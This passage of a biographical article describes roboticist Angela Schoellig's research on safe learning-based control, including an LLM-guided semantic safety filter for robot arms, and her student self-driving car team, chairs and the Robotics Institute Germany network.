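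The software also gives each method access to the equations of motion, which control engineers need and reinforcement learning researchers often do without. This made direct comparisons possible. Before any training, a predictive controller with a Gaussian process did as well as two standard reinforcement learning methods did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. The controller reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data those methods used. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the controller's reasonable starting model, so the result mostly shows the value of prior knowledge and could be quite different without such a model.

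On the cart task, a reinforcement learning method with an added safety layer eventually satisfied the safety constraints about as well as the predictive controller, but needed far more data. Training against one kind of disturbance did not necessarily help with another. A program trained against adversarial disturbances to its commands performed well with noisy commands, but less well with a pole of a different length.

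These systems are simple, and the team chose simulation over real robots partly so that more researchers could take part. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an outside group judged that safe-control-gym may be better than two older test suites for research on moving from simulation to real robots, because it can imitate more of the imperfections of real machines.

### A student team and its self-driving car

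Schoellig also helped to lead a much larger student project, Toronto's entry in the AutoDrive Challenge. General Motors and the engineering society SAE International launched the competition in 2017, and eight North American universities each had to turn an electric Chevrolet Bolt into a self-driving car. The university's dean of engineering asked Barfoot to write Toronto's application, a former team captain told The Varsity (*U of T students win first place in AutoDrive Challenge*, 2019). Schoellig's biography at the Technical University of Munich describes her as the team's principal faculty advisor from 2017. Barfoot was co-advisor, according to Momentum (2021), and Steven Waslander later supervised the team with them.

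The students received their car, which they named Zeus, in October 2017 and competed in the Arizona desert about six months later. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (Burnett, Schimpe and colleagues, 2018) credited the team's success to simple, robust algorithms. The car did not use a map made in advance. In U of T Engineering's *aUToronto team wins first AutoDrive Challenge*, Schoellig explained that the team "could only test in Canadian winter conditions", so it gave the car overlapping sensors and algorithms to cope with the desert sun.

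Besides driving, the judges scored teams on presenting their designs, examining the social effects of self-driving cars and building a mapping tool. On the track, the cars had to stop at a sign, stay in lane through sharp turns and avoid obstacles. Toronto came second, third and second in these driving tests, and won overall because it also did very well in the other categories.

aUToronto's second victory, in 2019, depended more on the car's driving than the first had. U of T Engineering's *aUToronto wins AutoDrive Challenge for second year in a row* lists first places for traffic signs, pedestrians, intersections and a final drive through a mock town. The students had collected more than 70,000 images to train the car to recognize pedestrians and traffic lights.

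The pandemic moved the 2020 contest online. Toronto won again and had the most points over the first three years, according to the University of Toronto's *For third year running, U of T Engineering team wins*. In 2021 the American teams met in Michigan, while the Canadian teams took part through reports, simulations and videos. Toronto placed first for the fourth time, according to the university's *U of T Engineering team places first in AutoDrive Challenge*, but Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M AutoDrive Challenge team wins first overall during final competition* (2021) reports that Texas A&M won the overall driving event in Michigan. Toronto's last two wins are therefore weaker evidence of how well its car drove than the 2019 result.

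By then the Toronto team had more than 70 members, mostly students. They designed the car's software and deserve at least as much credit for the victories as their three supervisors.

### Research chairs and prizes

Schoellig held several titles in Canada alongside her professorship, but they were not separate jobs. In 2018 she joined the faculty of the Vector Institute, a non-profit centre for AI research in Toronto, while still working at the university. The institute also lists her as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, an award she received in 2019. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) uses these chairs to fund AI researchers for several years and keep them in Canada.

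Schoellig held a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair, the level for researchers whose peers regard them as emerging leaders. The chairs are part of a federal programme that helps universities attract and keep researchers. According to her own biography, she was nominated in 2017 and received the chair in 2018, but the Humboldt Foundation gives 2019.

Her main prizes in this period were also for researchers fairly early in their careers. In 2017 she won a Sloan Research Fellowship, and *MIT Technology Review* named her one of its 35 innovators under 35. The conference Robotics: Science and Systems gave her its Early Career Spotlight Award in 2019. In 2022, the year she left for Munich, she received an Arthur B. McDonald Fellowship from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering.

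### Robots as tools

The *MIT Technology Review* award led to the 2017 interview in which Schoellig pointed out that a robot's mistake can cause a crash. In the University of Toronto's *U of T's Angela Schoellig named to MIT's list of Innovators*, she also rejected the idea that robots will replace people and compared them to earlier tools, "from a simple hammer to a computer." Her projects included a drone that lands on water to take pollution samples, and she was looking into drones that could bring defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest.

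Those examples support her view, since a drone that arrives before the ambulance does not put a paramedic out of work. Self-driving cars are a harder case because the later AutoDrive contests were about driverless ride-sharing, which could help society as a whole while replacing drivers. Schoellig added that nobody in the 1970s could predict how computers would change society and that robotics was at a similar point. If so, it was also too early to be confident that robots would not replace people.

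## Munich since 2022: the Humboldt Professorship, a national robotics network and current research

Schoellig took up her post at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on 1 April 2022 with an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, an award of up to five million euros over five years. It is meant to bring leading researchers to Germany, according to TUM's *Angela Schoellig named Humboldt Professor for AI 2021*. Her biographies give different years for the award because the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation lists her under the 2020 round, while TUM announced her as a Humboldt Professor "for AI 2021".

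The German chipmaker Infineon endowed her chair, "Safety, Performance and Reliability of Learning Systems". In its announcement, Infineon (2022) said it wanted to strengthen AI expertise in Munich and help train experts. Schoellig said if Germany made progress in this field and combined it with its traditional strengths in engineering and automation, it would have "a very good chance of taking the lead worldwide."

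Schoellig's post in Toronto has probably ended, though sources disagree. A Technical University of Munich profile and the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab's *People* page both list her as an associate professor there. But a longer Technical University of Munich biography puts the Toronto professorship before her move, and Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Angela Schoellig* describes her as a former professor there. One of her papers from October 2024 gives her affiliations in both cities, while one from October 2026 gives only Munich.

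### A network called an institute

In Berlin in June 2024, Schoellig and Tamim Asfour, a roboticist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presented the Robotics Institute Germany (RIG), a network of existing institutions. Schoellig coordinates it and Asfour is its spokesperson. The federal research ministry is funding it with 20 million euros from July 2024 to June 2028, according to TUM's *Robotics Institute Germany established* (2024).

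The network's full members are ten universities, the German Aerospace Center, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence and three Fraunhofer institutes. The University of Bonn's *Robotics Research from Bonn at the German Robotics Conference 2026* (2026) gives the total as 14, which matches this list if the Fraunhofer institutes count as one. The network also has more than 20 associated partners.

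RIG wants its members to do research together and share laboratories, software and data. It plans robotics courses at every level from secondary school to the doctorate, and closer work with industry. It also wants standard tests of real robots' skills, such as handling objects and crossing difficult terrain. Schoellig's group had worked on standard tests in simulation with safe-control-gym.

At the launch, Schoellig presented RIG as a response to heavy investment in AI-based robotics by well-known companies in the United States. The budget is small for that purpose. Divided equally among 14 members, it would give each about 360,000 euros a year, enough for a few researchers. RIG's value therefore depends largely on whether its members share their resources.

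By 2026 RIG had held two national conferences. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported that the second, in Cologne in March, drew over 800 participants and included the first RIG award for doctoral theses. Schoellig hosted the awards ceremony. The institute also reported that applications for RIG's paid summer internships there rose from 466 to 995 in a year, and it expected to take 26 interns in 2026.

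These figures suggest that RIG is good at attracting people, but they are little help in judging whether it is meeting its industrial aims. At the launch, TUM named stricter measures for those aims: the number and size of new start-ups, the number of patents, and direct funding from companies.

### Keeping water away from the laptop

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a safety filter that prevents a robot arm from hitting objects and also enforces common-sense limits, such as not carrying a full cup of water over a laptop. An ordinary safety filter would allow that movement because the space above the laptop is empty.

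Lukas Brunke, one of Schoellig's doctoral students, worked in both Toronto and Munich. SiQi Zhou moved from the Toronto lab to the Munich team after her doctorate and later became an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada.

The program builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from about 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements and labels each object in it. It then queries a large language model about the object in the robot's gripper and each object nearby. For a cup and a laptop, the questions are whether the cup may pass above the laptop, whether the robot should take extra care near the laptop, and whether the robot may tilt the cup. The program repeats the questions about position several times and uses the majority answer.

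The program turns the answer "not above the laptop" into geometry that a controller can use. It takes the measured shape of the laptop, extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result. A function h is positive when the gripper is outside this surface, zero on it and negative inside. The program can do the same for 12 spatial relations, including "under" and "around".

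The filter then looks for the command u that minimizes

‖u − u_cmd‖² + w·L(u)

subject to dh_i/dt ≥ −α_i(h_i) for every limit i

Here u_cmd is the proposed command, a list of speeds for the arm's seven joints. The first term keeps the new command as close to u_cmd as possible. The second penalizes rotation, and its weight w is zero if the robot may turn the object freely. The last line limits how quickly each h can fall. The function α_i is zero at the boundary and grows with distance from it, so the arm must slow down as it approaches the boundary. Collisions, the arm's own body and the range of its joints all give limits of the same form.

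In a simplified case, a gripper moves along a line towards a limit at 1.0 and has reached 0.9, so h is 0.1. If α(h) = 2·h, the gripper may approach the limit at a speed of at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The filter cuts a proposed speed of 0.5 to 0.2, but leaves a speed of 0.15 or any movement away from the limit unchanged. At 0.95, the maximum speed falls to 0.1. In theory, the gripper can get ever closer to the limit but never cross it.

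The filter makes the robot more careful by using a smaller α. Reducing this gain to a quarter would lower the maximum speed at 0.9 from 0.2 to 0.05. Brunke and his colleagues used the same factor when they demonstrated caution with a cup of water near some books.

The rule about tilting is weaker than the others. It is only a penalty, because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permissible command. This is Level I safety on the scale from the lab's 2021 review. In the experiments, the rule reduced the arm's median rotation speed by about 75 per cent, which makes a spill less likely but still possible.

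### Does the filter work?

The team tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered remotely. They used three tabletop scenes and repeated five movements for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The table shows four of the combinations, with the average share of time the arm broke at least one limit.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
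|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The semantic filter also scored zero in the other four combinations. With the sponge, the collision filter was enough on its own, since a dry sponge can pass over a book without harm.

In a user study, people moving bottles completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it. The team also tried the filter in a kitchen, on movements that a neural network had learned. It kept the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove.

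The team measured violations against the limits that the program itself had generated. The zeros therefore show that the filter reliably enforces its list of limits, but not that the list is right.

Brunke and colleagues compared the language model's answers with a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When the program put everything into one question, the model found 78 per cent of the real hazards, and only 29 per cent of the constraints it proposed were correct. Using separate questions raised these figures to 99 and 60 per cent. At those rates, the program would catch 99 of every 100 real hazards and add about 66 needless constraints.

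That is preferable for a robot near people, although too many restrictions may leave it unable to do its job. The team adjusted its questions until the results on its test set were good enough, so accuracy in an unfamiliar home could be lower. But the language model was GPT-4o, and the much stronger models available by late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes.

### When the robot misreads the scene

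None of the experiments tested what happens when the program mislabels an object, but its design allows a reasonable guess. If it mistook the laptop for a metal tray, the language model would probably permit water above it, and the filter would then let the cup pass over the laptop. The arm still wouldn't hit the laptop, because the collision limits depend on an object's measured shape, not its name. If the cameras missed the laptop altogether, both kinds of protection would disappear.

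A map can also go out of date. In the experiments, only the robot moved anything in the scenes, so a laptop that someone put down later would not have been on the map. The team listed changing environments as future work, and a student in Munich took up the problem in 2025.

The arm is therefore mathematically guaranteed to respect the hard limits only if the map and the list of hazards are correct. Earlier safety filters had a similar condition, but an engineer usually supplied the limits. Here a language model supplies them. This lets the robot handle objects that no engineer planned for, but it also adds a new source of error.

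### Robots that fail and drones that dance

A safety filter also can't detect whether a robot is about to fail at its task. The neural networks in the kitchen experiment were diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and generate short sequences of movements. A robot controlled by such a network can stay within every safety limit and still reach for the wrong place or drop a cup.

In 2025 Ralf Römer, a doctoral student in Munich, published a method with Schoellig and other colleagues for predicting these failures while the robot is working. It checks for two warning signs: camera images unlike those from training, and proposed movements that vary widely when the network generates several for the same situation. The program raises an alarm only if both signs are strong. It sets the thresholds from successful runs, so it doesn't require examples of failure. Both signs may be absent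 if the network consistently makes the same mistake in a familiar scene.

SwarmGPT, another 2025 project, returned to a subject of Schoellig's doctorate, flying drones to music. A language model proposes a choreography for a piece of music, and a motion planner alters it so that a group of drones can fly it without colliding. As with the semantic filter, the language model supplies knowledge that is hard to write as equations, while more conventional methods handle the physical limits. The planner can't correct a dance that doesn't suit the music, but a poor dance does much less harm than a missed hazard in a kitchen.

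### Ten years of learning-based control

Since 2016 Schoellig has helped organize sessions on learning-based control at a large annual control conference. Her co-organizers are Matthias Müller of Leibniz University Hannover, Melanie Zeilinger of ETH Zurich and Sebastian Trimpe of RWTH Aachen University, who once shared an office with her in Zurich. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), written after 30 sessions and 182 papers, reviews what researchers in the field have learned.

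Their main conclusion is that the two disciplines complement each other. Machine learning widens the range of systems and tasks that engineers can handle, and control theory provides the structure needed for stability and safety. This view is unsurprising, since they run the sessions. The trade-offs they describe between data, prior knowledge and guarantees are much the same as in the lab's 2021 review.

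One of the tutorial's examples suggests that safety need not slow learning down. In a simulation, a program learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within a set range. With a safety filter, the cart stayed in range throughout training, and the program reached good results after fewer attempts than without one, probably because the filter kept it from practicing in positions that were no use for the task. This is a single simple example, though, and a filter that is too strict could block movements the program needs to try.

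Many challenges remain open. Robots should keep learning as conditions change, without forgetting what they know or losing their guarantees, and with limited computing power. They also need reliable estimates of their own uncertainty while the model is changing. Schoellig and her colleagues want more work on groups of robots and on hybrid systems, two gaps her lab had already identified in a 2021 review. Another open question is how control theory could shape the learning itself, for example through reward design, instead of only checking the result.

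In the tutorial, Schoellig and her colleagues also call for better benchmarks that measure safety and the amount of data and prior knowledge a method needs, as well as its performance. Only 38 of the 182 papers, about 21 per cent, came with open-source code. They call this an encouraging basis, which seems generous because researchers who want to check or build on one of the other 144 papers may have to write the software themselves.

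Data from real robots is also becoming easier to collect on a large scale. In October 2026, TUM (2026) opened RoboGym, a centre where around 100 humanoid and service robots are to learn skills in 48 training cells. This could reduce the cost of collecting such data, a problem Schoellig had pointed out in 2017.

### Tools, ChatGPT and exports

Schoellig still describes robots as tools. In TUM's *Robotics and AI as the decathlon of engineering sciences* (2023), she called a robot the continuation of "what humans have been doing since the Stone Age". She had made a similar comparison in 2017, between robots and a hammer. Both comparisons are weak because a hammer does nothing until someone uses it, whereas she wants robots that make their own plans.

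Her example in that article was a robot that has to find a room in an unfamiliar building. According to India Education Diary's reprint, *Technical University of Munich prof considers Robotics and AI as primary forces*, a programmer who doesn't know every detail of the route can't write the instructions in advance. The robot therefore has to recognize the elevator, press the right button without pushing too hard, and ask for directions if necessary. She also wanted it to share what it learned with other robots, and compared this with ChatGPT, which learned from what many people had posted on the internet. But robots have different bodies and sensors, so one machine's experience may not suit another.

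Most of her other public statements have been about German industry. At the launch of RIG she said that intelligent robots could become the country's "next big export hit". In September 2024 she discussed the state of German robotics on a podcast by *MIT Technology Review*, according to MCML's *Angela Schoellig at Deep Dive Podcast* (2024). On another podcast, *Blaue Couch*, she called for faster commercialization, closer cooperation between universities and companies, and more investment in start-ups, according to *"Blaue Couch" with Angela Schoellig*, a summary by her Munich robotics institute, MIRMI. She has a stake in this, since she coordinates a network that depends on public money and is supposed to produce start-ups. Still, her criticism is more specific than her remark about exports, since she says that Germany's research is strong but too little of it reaches the market.

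The Humboldt Foundation introduces Schoellig's work by asking what limits robots' decision-making needs to keep them "from becoming a threat". The wording is the foundation's, not hers. Her own research deals mostly with concrete dangers, such as a crash, a spill or a fire.
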